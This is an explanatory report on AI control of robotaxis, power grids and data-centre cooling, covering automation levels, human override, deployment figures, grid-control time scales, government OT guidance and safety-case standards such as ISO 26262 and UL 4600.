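# AI control of vehicle fleets and critical infrastructure: safety assurance, human override and efficiency

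## What AI systems control today, and the basic terms

AI control of vehicles and infrastructure is the use of machine-learning software to operate physical equipment, such as a taxi, a cooling plant or part of an electricity grid. Engineers have long built automatic regulators that hold an engine's speed or a boiler's pressure steady, and they can usually calculate beforehand how such a device will respond. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, so it can handle situations for which nobody could write out rules, such as a cyclist swerving around a double-parked van. However, its designers find it much harder to establish what it will do in a situation that is new to it.

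Most operating experience so far comes from robotaxis, which are taxis with nobody at the wheel. AI directly controls far less in electricity grids and industrial plants. Mistakes there also have different consequences, because a car in trouble can usually pull over, while a grid has to keep running.

### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, a professional body that writes standards for the vehicle industry, divides driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. The levels depend on what the human and the system each do while the system is switched on.

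| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed together | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within stated conditions | System | A person, after a request to take over |
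| 4 | Performs the whole driving task within stated conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Performs the whole driving task wherever a human could drive | System | System |

At Level 2, the car can steer, accelerate and brake for long periods, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and correct the system without being prompted. From Level 3 up, the system monitors the road, and the standard calls it an automated driving system (ADS), meaning the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. A person in a Level 3 car may look away but must stay awake and ready to take over, since a request can come at any time. At Level 4, the system must handle its own failures without anyone ready to take over, so a robotaxi can drive with no one in the driver's seat.

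A level describes how the driving is divided between the human and the system, and a high level does not guarantee good driving. By the test in the table, Tesla's robotaxi service operates at Level 4 in Dallas and Level 2 in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Dallas, its Model Y cars have run around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat since 11 November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). In the Bay Area, the service still runs under human supervision, according to a report on Tesla's longer service hours by the Hindi-language news outlet Amar Ujala (2026). Human supervisors may be partly responsible for safe miles in the Bay Area, so those miles are weak evidence that the Dallas cars are safe.

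### Operational design domain and minimal risk condition

The stated conditions at Levels 3 and 4 are called the operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which engineers designed the system. A domain might include city streets in rain but exclude snow and unpaved roads. The system has to detect when it is about to leave its domain, which can be difficult because construction can change a familiar street overnight. Companies can also run a service within narrower limits than the design allows, as Waymo did in November 2026 when it suspended freeway rides in every market after a California ban (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

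The fallback is whatever takes over when the AI system fails or leaves its domain. For a Level 4 vehicle, the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that the vehicle must reach when it cannot continue its trip. Pulling into a parking bay clearly meets this definition, but a car that stops in a traffic lane is also stable and stationary, and its passengers may still be at risk. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that when at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted on the roads of Wuhan in the spring of 2026, some riders hesitated to step out into heavy traffic.

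### How control of a grid or plant works

A grid has no such stopped state. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, and switching everything off would cause the harm that a fallback is meant to prevent. Operators therefore control grids in layers, so that automatic controls respond to most disturbances long before a person hears of them.

At the lowest level of a power grid's control system, sensors measure voltage, current, frequency and temperature, and local controllers act directly on the readings. A protective relay opens a circuit breaker when it detects a short circuit, and a governor feeds more steam or water to a turbine when the grid's frequency drops. Field computers in each substation gather the readings and pass commands to the switches. A communications and display system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) links the substations to a control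 room, where operators see the whole network and can open a breaker a hundred kilometres away.

Control-room software also estimates the state of the network from incomplete measurements, works out how much each power station should produce, and checks that the grid meets the N-1 criterion, the rule that it must survive the loss of any single element. The layers work on time scales ranging from fractions of a second at the relay to hours or days in planning.

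An industrial plant has similar layers on a single site, usually with a separate protection system that shuts the process down when pressure or temperature passes a limit. Engineers call all of this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from the company's office computers.

An AI system can be used at any of these layers, either to advise an operator or to control equipment directly. Suppose a model calculates that a cooling plant could run its chilled water one degree warmer. The model is giving advice if an operator sees the new setting on a screen and decides whether to enter it. In closed-loop control, the model sends the setting straight to the plant's controller and uses the resulting temperatures to choose the next one, without a person approving each action.

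One way to distinguish advice from closed-loop control is to ask whether the equipment would still change if everybody left the control room. By this test, an AI system whose choices take effect unless an operator vetoes them within thirty seconds is closed-loop control, even if it feels like advice. The boundary can also shift without a formal decision. Operators who have accepted a thousand good recommendations may approve the next one without reading it. A demand forecast that feeds automatically into a generation schedule can change the output of power stations, even though nobody labelled it a controller.

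Relays and governors have always used closed-loop control. What is new is using a learned model to replace them or sit above them. A robotaxi is entirely a closed-loop system of this new kind. Its operator can still offer remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice or confirmation to the vehicle while it continues to drive itself.

### The parts of human override

Human override is a person's ability to notice a problem, decide what to do, and change what the system does before harm occurs. A stop button provides only a small part of this ability. The problem has to show up somewhere the person is looking, and they have to understand it well enough to tell, for example, a faulty sensor from a real surge in temperature. They then have to decide what to do, often between two bad options. They also need the authority to act without being punished for a cautious shutdown, and the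 means to act, such as a steering wheel or a working link to the breaker. There has to be enough time for all these steps before the harm occurs.

To override an AI system, a person must be able to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, has no steering wheel or accelerator pedal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. A skilled driver in the passenger seat might notice, understand and decide within a second and still have no way to steer. A control-room operator often has the opposite problem, with every switch within reach but forty alarms arriving at once, which makes it hard to understand what is wrong.

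A little arithmetic shows why strength in one part cannot make up for weakness in another. Count authority and means as one part, which leaves five, and suppose purely for illustration that each succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones did. The whole override then works with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

Perfect authority and a perfect stop button would raise this only to about 0.66, because the other four parts would still fail as often as before. The total time a person takes to notice, understand, decide and act must also be shorter than the time until harm. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 29 metres a second, so it travels about 145 metres if the person needs five seconds for the whole sequence.

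### Deployment in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It operated in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), and La Nación's *Llegan a las calles autos sin asiento para el conductor* put its fleet at almost 4,000 vehicles. A city-by-city estimate by Bloomberg, relayed in September by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, is consistent with that total. It lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver. Roughly two-thirds of the fleet thus works in three metropolitan areas, so Waymo's record may not carry over to places with different weather and road habits.

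The most reliable trip counts come from California, where robotaxi companies report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. The filings show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nationally, Waymo claimed more than 400,000 rides a week in February, when it served six metropolitan areas, Infobae reported. California alone is now close to that number, so the national total is probably well above it.

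The size of Tesla's fleet is harder to determine. On 17 November the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, but Teslarati cautioned that registration does not mean a car is carrying riders. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari cites a crowd-sourced tracker that put Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 at the start of December. The 10 million miles is Tesla's own claim, and Kothari could not establish whether it includes supervised driving or earlier testing. Waymo had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August, roughly 20 times Tesla's figure, although the two companies have similar numbers of cars registered in Texas.

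Amazon's Zoox has only about 100 vehicles, according to La Nación. It designed them from scratch, with facing seats and no driver's controls, whereas Waymo adapts existing models. Zoox has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas, and in November it began carrying employees and their friends and families in Santa Monica, as the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026) reported. In October it was still waiting for state approval to charge for rides in San Francisco.

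The Chinese fleets are similar in size to the American ones, though the published figures need some explanation. Baidu (2026) reports that its Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities and more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by the end of October. The cities include some, such as London and Hong Kong, where Apollo Go was still testing, and many of the kilometres were driven with a safety driver aboard. In the spring, when the total was a little over 300 million kilometres, about 190 million had been fully driverless by Baidu's own account. Singh reported that figure, along with a count of more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, the service's largest market in China.

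Its rival Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September, according to Pony AI's unaudited quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It aims for 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026). In September it began driverless test rides with invited passengers in Zagreb. A third Chinese company, WeRide, also runs commercial services in several cities.

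Electric utilities give AI much less control. They use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, according to Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. Both uses are mainly advisory, since a forecast or a ranked list of transformers does not open a breaker by itself. Uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards what information an AI system had used or why it had acted. Engineers who cannot do this after an event are unlikely to manage it during one, when they have less time, so the utilities' caution seems justified.

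### The conflict between efficiency and intervention

The economic case for going further is still strong in both fields. A driverless taxi saves a driver's wages but removes the person best placed to take the wheel. Closed-loop control of a plant saves the minutes an operator spends reading and approving each change, when the operator could also refuse it. A controller that runs a power line closer to its limit delivers more electricity through the same wires, but uses up spare capacity that would have given people time to respond to a fault.

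Robotaxi companies still rely on people. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times for every hundred rides. Each of these stops for help costs money, so Waymo has a reason to reduce them. The gains from AI control come from removing people, delays and spare margin, all of which human intervention depends on.

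## Choosing which decisions an AI system may take

Running a power grid involves many separate jobs that differ in speed and in how much harm a mistake can do, so engineers have to decide job by job what to give to AI. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a utility might let a model forecast tomorrow's demand and propose a schedule for power stations, but still require a person to issue the schedule.

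### The time scales of grid control

| Function | Typical time | Could a person act in time? | What a wrong action does | Can it be undone? | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Tens of milliseconds | No | Disconnects healthy equipment or leaves a short circuit connected | A breaker can reclose in seconds, but burnt equipment needs replacing | Very little, beyond small models that detect anomalies in some local controllers |
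| Frequency control | Seconds | Only to switch off a faulty controller | Pushes frequency away from its target | Usually, within seconds or minutes | Predicts how frequency will move |
| Dispatch (setting each station's output) | Minutes | Yes, for a few changes at a time | Overloads lines or uses up reserves | Usually, at the next dispatch | Forecasts demand |
| Commitment (choosing which stations to run) | Hours to days | Yes | Leaves too little plant running | Slowly, because a cold plant takes hours to start | Forecasts demand |

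When a tree falls on a power line, a relay typically detects the short circuit within one or two cycles of the alternating current, or about 17 to 33 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. The breaker opens a few cycles later, so the line is often disconnected within a tenth of a second. A person needs about twice that long just to react to a flash of light. Engineers therefore decide how the relay should respond months earlier, when they choose its settings.

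The effects of a wrong decision at this speed can spread a long way. On 14 August 2003, when nearby lines were already under strain, a relay in Ohio disconnected the Sammis–Star transmission line, although the line had no short circuit. The relay used no AI and worked as its engineers had set it, but heavy current and low voltage had produced readings that matched its settings for a fault. According to the final report of the U.S.–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the loss of that line set off the uncontrolled part of a blackout in an area with about 50 million people. The cascade was essentially complete within eight minutes.

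Frequency control is slow enough for a person to supervise but too fast for them to approve each action. After the governors have responded, central software sends new output targets to power stations every few seconds. If an operator sees the frequency swinging, they can suspend the software and hold the stations at their current output. The next signal can correct most errors, unless the frequency has fallen so far that relays start disconnecting customers.

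Dispatch gives people more time to intervene. Many grid operators recalculate each power station's output every five minutes, using conventional optimisation software that looks for the cheapest combination the lines can carry. A person can question one strange value in that time but cannot check several hundred.

Operators have hours to review a commitment decision, which sets which power plants will run, but mistakes can be harder to undo than in dispatch, which sets how much each running plant generates. A large steam plant may need ten hours or more to start from cold. If an operator discovers at five o'clock that the forecast missed that evening's peak, starting the plant then will not help in time.

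### Time, reversibility and reach

As a rule of thumb, the decision to give an AI system closed-loop control of any function should depend on how much time a person would have to intervene, whether anyone could reverse the action, and how far an error could spread.

Closed-loop control can be acceptable even when there is too little time for human approval. Suppose a model adjusts one battery every four seconds, and separate hardware limits each adjustment to a megawatt. Nobody could approve each adjustment, but the next one can reverse a mistake, and a megawatt would have little effect on a large grid. If a utility installs the same model in 400 substations, the timing and reversibility of each adjustment stay the same, but a single faulty update could disturb all 400 at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

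Reversibility has to cover the consequences as well as the action. An operator can reclose a breaker in seconds, but that does not restart the power stations that shut down while it was open. Reach is the hardest of these properties to judge, since it depends on the state of the grid. Opening a line may be harmless on a mild spring night but could overload neighbouring lines on a hot afternoon. A utility could therefore allow closed-loop control in normal conditions and restrict the system to giving advice when reserves are low.

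The same checks help divide decisions between a robotaxi and its remote staff. A remote operator cannot brake in time for a child who runs into the road, so the vehicle has to make that decision itself. The decision whether to drive around a closed junction can usually wait for remote assistance. A braking error by one car also affects fewer people than a fault that halts a whole fleet, as happened to Baidu in Wuhan.

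### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

Government security agencies have come to a similarly cautious position, set out most fully in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guidance with the FBI, the US National Security Agency's AI centre and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It concentrates on machine learning, on large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to a prompt, and on AI agents, which can take actions on their own.

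The agencies ask infrastructure owners to understand the particular risks of AI, establish that they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies group possible uses of AI by level in the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network.

| Level | What it contains | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or identify deviations |
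| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, including SCADA | Finding early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving workflows with agents and LLMs, and analysing plant and office data for threats |

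Nearly all of these uses are advisory. The main exception is Level 1, where a system might act directly on equipment to balance loads or maintain a safe state. The agencies place predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at Levels 4 and 5, where an LLM might work on data exported from the plant.

The agencies' firmest judgement is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. One reason is that an LLM can fabricate plausible but false information. The agencies also note that engineers usually build randomness into LLMs, so the same input can produce different answers. This makes testing less useful, since a model that handled an emergency correctly once might handle it differently the next time. The judgement does not rule out using an LLM to summarise alarms for an operator, but a summary that omits the critical alarm could still determine what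 the operator does.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit how far any kind of AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. The AI may respond too slowly for the equipment, or act so quickly that a problem grows before operators notice. Adding a person cannot fix either problem in a function that takes milliseconds, so in practice the advice means keeping the conventional relay for protection. For slower functions, the agencies suggest defining when a person must step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. They also want owners to define when a plant should revert to its non-AI controls.

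Before any of this, owners should ask whether an established technology would do the job. The guidance works through a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and it requires false alarms to be rare. The agencies tell owners to compare false alarms with how often real faults occur, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 generators are about to fail, and that a model catches 4 of them but also flags 2% of the healthy ones. The expected number of false alarms is

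0.02 × 995 ≈ 20,

so only 4 of about 24 alarms, or one in six, are real. Such a model could usefully tell engineers which generators to inspect. If it shut generators down automatically, it would disconnect five healthy machines for every failing one.

A utility may also acquire an AI function without choosing to, because some vendors now build AI into their devices. The agencies advise owners to use contracts that require vendors to give details of these features and let owners disable them.

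The guidance leaves the hardest judgement to the owner. The word "limit" stops short of a ban, and the agencies give no number of seconds or megawatts beyond which a person must approve an action. In August, EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, announced SAFERai.power, a project that could fill part of this gap. It is to produce a shared framework with levels of autonomy, tiers of use and lists of failure modes, plus an open-source assessment tool. More than 25 founding members are contributing, including utilities, regulators and technology companies.

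### From recommendations to direct control in Google's data centres

Cooling a data centre is a comparatively favourable case for closed-loop control. Temperatures usually change over minutes, operators can reverse most settings, and an error mainly affects one site. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began with advice. It trained neural networks on records of temperatures, power and pump speeds to predict power usage effectiveness, which is

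total energy used by the site ÷ energy used by its computers.

The AI system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres used neural networks to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that it could discard recommendations likely to break operating limits. Evans and Gao reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016) that the system cut cooling energy by up to 40% in a live test, and total overhead by 15%. Overhead is the amount by which a site's power usage effectiveness, its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, exceeds 1.0.

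Operators found that vetting and entering the recommendations took too much effort, so DeepMind and Google moved to direct control. Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control* (2018) describes the new arrangement. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of many combinations of settings, and chose the one that would use the least energy within safety limits. It sent those settings to the site's own control system, which checked them again before applying them.

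The operators defined the safety limits, and the designers kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. The system estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded the low-confidence ones. Operators could switch the cooling from AI control to conventional rules at any time. With these safeguards in place, people set limits and monitored the system instead of approving each action.

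By the company's own figures, savings under direct control rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. The 30% was an average under deliberately tight limits, while the earlier 40% from advice was a maximum, so the figures don't show that direct control performed worse.

Later results elsewhere have been smaller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reported that DeepMind's methods cut energy use by about 9% and 13% at two commercial facilities. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that directly controlled air-cooling units in a working data centre. The system learned from past operating records, which avoided the risk of experimenting on live equipment during training. It saved 14–21% of cooling energy over 2,000 hours of experiments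 without breaching safety limits.

Those 2,000 hours amount to about 83 days. If breaches occur at random at a constant rate, a trial of that length with no breaches shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one every 28 days (3 ÷ 2,000 per hour). The trial is good evidence of savings, but it was too short to show as much about rare failures.

DeepMind has since worked on a much faster process, controlling the plasma in fusion reactors. In POWER Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*, Dario Gil, the US Department of Energy's under secretary for science, describes DeepMind's work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems and others on doing this in real time. Plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, so no operator could approve each adjustment. But no customers depend on an experimental reactor for electricity, and a failure would mostly be confined to the machine.

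### The Genesis Mission's grid projects

Gil also directs the Genesis Mission, a US government programme launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI and supercomputers. The Department of Energy's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* sets out the programme's grid challenge, which aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve electricity cost and reliability by at least 10%. The department argues that utilities hold the necessary data but tolerate little risk, and it offers its own test sites for new tools.

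The largest grid project described so far is a planning tool. Brookhaven Lab leads a three-year, $14.2 million effort to develop GridFM, a foundation model, meaning a large model that engineers can adapt to many tasks. GridFM estimates how electricity would flow through a network under different conditions, including after the loss of a line. Gil's example for POWER Magazine was a study of the Texas grid with more than 1,000 possible connection points, 4,000 possible failures and ten daily patterns of demand in five-minute steps. A day contains 288 such steps, so the study needs about

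1,000 × 4,000 × 10 × 288 ≈ 11.5 billion calculations.

Gil estimated the time at 20 years with conventional methods and two months with GridFM. Meeting Brookhaven's target of a billion scenarios in 24 hours would cut it to less than two weeks. These are all projections. Planners would have time to check the most important results with conventional software before building anything, so this is a sensible use of AI even if some estimates are wrong.

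The department is also developing AI agents for interconnection, the process by which a new power station or large customer applies to join the grid. Gil cites grid operators' estimates that 80–90% of developers' applications are deficient. The agents are meant to help applicants find and correct errors before they apply, which might allow studies to start up to a year sooner. A wrong suggestion would normally delay one applicant, and the grid operator would still review the application.

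Another agent-based project, planned by Rohan Basu Roy and colleagues at the University of Utah's SCI Institute, comes closer to control. Its three agents would use dynamic pricing to take advantage of data centres' flexibility about when they run computing jobs. Delaying one job is easy to reverse, but the effect on the grid could still be large, because the biggest planned data centres would draw several gigawatts and many sites responding to the same price could change demand abruptly.

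GRID OPS AI, led by Oklahoma State University, is aimed at grid operation itself. An Oklahoma electric cooperative is a partner, and a larger utility is supplying data. The project's full title describes its AI as "distributionally robust, physics informed." "Distributionally robust" usually means choosing actions that work across a range of plausible forecasts, and "physics informed" means building physical laws into the model. These methods could reduce errors, but people would still have to choose between using the system for advice and giving it closed-loop control.

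These projects are at an early stage. The programme's first-year total reached 297 projects across all fields of science in October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The initial awards pay teams to demonstrate research workflows and evaluate whether AI improves them (National Laboratory of the Rockies [NLR], 2026). The awards do not authorise AI control of a working grid, and simulation results for grid agents are not enough by themselves to authorise it.

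Foundation models could nevertheless make planning and control harder to keep separate. NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* lists forecasting, scenario generation and "control and operations support" among the tasks for which engineers could adapt one. A utility that already trusts a model for planning may be tempted to reuse it in the control room, where people have less time to catch its errors. If many utilities adapted the same model, they could also make the same mistakes. Each new use therefore needs its own check of how much time people have to intervene, whether the decision can be reversed and how far its effects could spread, however well the model performed in its last use.

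## Identifying hazards and building the safety case

After a company decides which decisions an AI system may take, it has to show that the system takes them safely enough. Waymo and several other developers of driverless vehicles do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases predate driverless cars, and Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

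Engineers define how the system will be used, list the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, derive requirements, gather evidence, write the argument and submit it to independent review. They usually repeat these steps several times because tests reveal hazards that nobody had listed. Companies carry out the steps differently, and Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready for the road.

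### Defining the use and choosing the standards

The description "a car that drives itself in traffic jams" is too vague to test. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) defines such a system more fully, including when it must not switch on and when it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car stops in its lane.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that Waymo's definition covers the vehicle, how the service runs, the operational design domain and the intended fleet size. Fleet size matters because events that are rare for one car happen often across a large fleet. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year and a certain dangerous situation arises once in 10 million miles, ten cars would meet it about once in 20 years, but 4,000 cars would meet it about 20 times a year.

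Five standards cover most of the work that follows.

| Standard | Edition | What it contributes | Example of a problem it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second, 2010 | Integrity levels for electronic safety functions in any industry | A plant's emergency shutdown does not operate |
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Functional safety of vehicle electronics | The brake computer crashes |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Harm without any fault | A working camera misses a white lorry against a bright sky |
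| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case for a whole autonomous product | A stopped robotaxi blocks a fire engine |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI components in road vehicles | The training images include too few wheelchair users |

Committees have been working on third editions of IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, so a safety case has to name the edition it follows. Unlike the other standards, UL 4600 leaves much of the judgement to the company. Its publisher, ULSE, describes it as a process framework for developing a safety case, without required test criteria.

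### Listing the hazards

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 start from malfunctions. For each one, they rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and whether the people involved could still avoid harm. These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A to D, with the strictest development requirements at D. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that rating people's ability to avoid harm is a potential problem for vehicles without a driver.

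ISO 21448 extends the search for hazards to cases where nothing has broken, but the designers left something out of the specification or the technology isn't good enough for a particular situation. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the back of an articulated bus it was following. Its sensors had detected the rear half of the bus, but the car ignored it and tracked the front half.

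Both standards concentrate on harm from the vehicle's own behaviour, mainly crashes. A robotaxi that stops because its software cannot handle a situation may avoid a crash but still delay an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work by the time Koopman and Widen wrote. UL 4600 covers more of these problems because it counts damage to property and the environment as losses, and it gives engineers long lists of things to consider.

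System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding hazards by examining control decisions. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Then they draw a diagram of every controller, the commands it gives and the information it receives. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, they work out what could cause each harmful action or omission.

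The command to pull over after a collision is usually sensible, but it is unsafe if somebody is under the car. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of her, and then dragged her as it pulled to the side of the road. An STPA analyst could have found this hazard by asking when pulling over would be dangerous, without predicting the whole chain of events. The analyst would then require the car to stay still after a collision until it has located everyone involved.

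A grid controller might tell hundreds of batteries when to charge. An unsafe control action would be to keep them charging after the grid's frequency has started to fall. This could happen if a communications fault kept repeating an old reading of exactly 60 hertz. The batteries would work perfectly while drawing power the grid lacked. One possible requirement is that the controller cancel charging when its reading is more than two seconds old. A rule to stop all battery activity would be dangerous because it would also cut off batteries that were supplying power, which would deepen the shortage.

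### Setting an acceptance criterion

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and calls a risk unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the circumstances. An engineer still needs a criterion precise enough to apply. Three common ones are:

- **As low as reasonably practicable:** the company must keep reducing risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than its benefit justifies. This criterion comes from British safety law.
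- **At least as good as the existing system:** the new system must match the overall safety of what it replaces. French railways use this rule under the name *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or GAMAB.
- **Better than a human driver on average:** the automated vehicle must cause fewer injuries and deaths than human driving. Engineers call this a positive risk balance.

The same vehicle can pass one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose new robotaxi software causes 20% fewer injuries per mile than human drivers, while the version it replaces caused 30% fewer, and that a $200 sensor would prevent a tenth of the remaining injuries. The new software has a positive risk balance. It fails GAMAB if the old software counts as the existing system, but passes if human drivers do. Under the British criterion, the company would probably have to fit the sensor in both cases.

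The natural benchmark for an AI grid controller is the conventional control it would replace, since grids have no equivalent of the average human driver used to judge autonomous vehicles. This benchmark is demanding because grid operators have refined that equipment for decades.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* expresses a positive risk balance as

k × injury rate with the system < injury rate with human drivers.

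The inequality must hold at each level of injury severity, so a fall in minor injuries cannot make up for a rise in deaths. Setting k above 1 requires a margin. The framework leaves out collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write UL 4600, argues in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that companies distort net harm when they discount crashes for which they are not mostly to blame. His objection is especially strong if the figures for human drivers still include such crashes.

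An average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. If human drivers in a city killed 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians over some period, and robotaxis covering the same miles killed 20 occupants and 60 pedestrians, total deaths would fall by 20% but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Koopman (2024) therefore treats a positive risk balance as only one of seven considerations, along with others such as risk transfer, negligent driving and conformity to safety standards.

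Regulators differ in how they use the average. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both use human driving as their baseline. Koopman and Widen note that the US federal vehicle safety regulator looks for specific defects and patterns of harm, and has not historically considered a vehicle's net risk balance. A company with a good average safety record could still face a recall there.

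### Turning the criterion into requirements

An acceptance criterion applies to the whole system, so engineers have to work out what each part must achieve. The integrity levels in IEC 61508 seem to offer a shortcut. For a safety function that works continuously, the standard sets these ranges:

| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
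| SIL 2 | From 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | From 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | From 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, this is

(1.2 ÷ 100,000,000) × 30 = 0.00000036 deaths per hour,

or about 3.6 in 10 million, which falls inside the SIL 2 range. It would be a mistake to conclude that a robotaxi with SIL 2 components is as safe as a human driver. The death rate counts outcomes from every cause, including drunkenness and other people's mistakes. A SIL range applies to dangerous failures of one safety function, and many such failures harm nobody.

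*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models the steps between a failure and an accident. In the model, an accident can happen only if there is a hazard on the road, such as a car braking ahead. The automated vehicle may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or miss it, and some hazards disappear without causing a collision even if the vehicle never detects them.

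An example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Suppose a robotaxi meets ten braking hazards an hour and overlooks one in 2 million. Its rate of dangerous perception failures is 5 in a million per hour, in the SIL 1 range. If half of the overlooked hazards lead to a crash and one crash in 50 kills someone, the death rate from this cause is

0.000005 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.00000005 per hour,

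or about one-seventh of the human figure. The vehicle has many other functions, though, and engineers have to add up the deaths that all of them might cause. They also have to allow for failures that coincide. Heavy rain can degrade the cameras and lengthen the braking distance at the same time.

### Gathering evidence about learned components

Traditional methods work best when engineers can specify what a component should do and then inspect how it does it. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, since it would have to cover people in costumes and people carrying large objects. A learned system's behaviour depends instead on the examples its developers collected. If they retrain it to improve its detection at night, its daytime performance may also change, and some of their earlier evidence may no longer apply.

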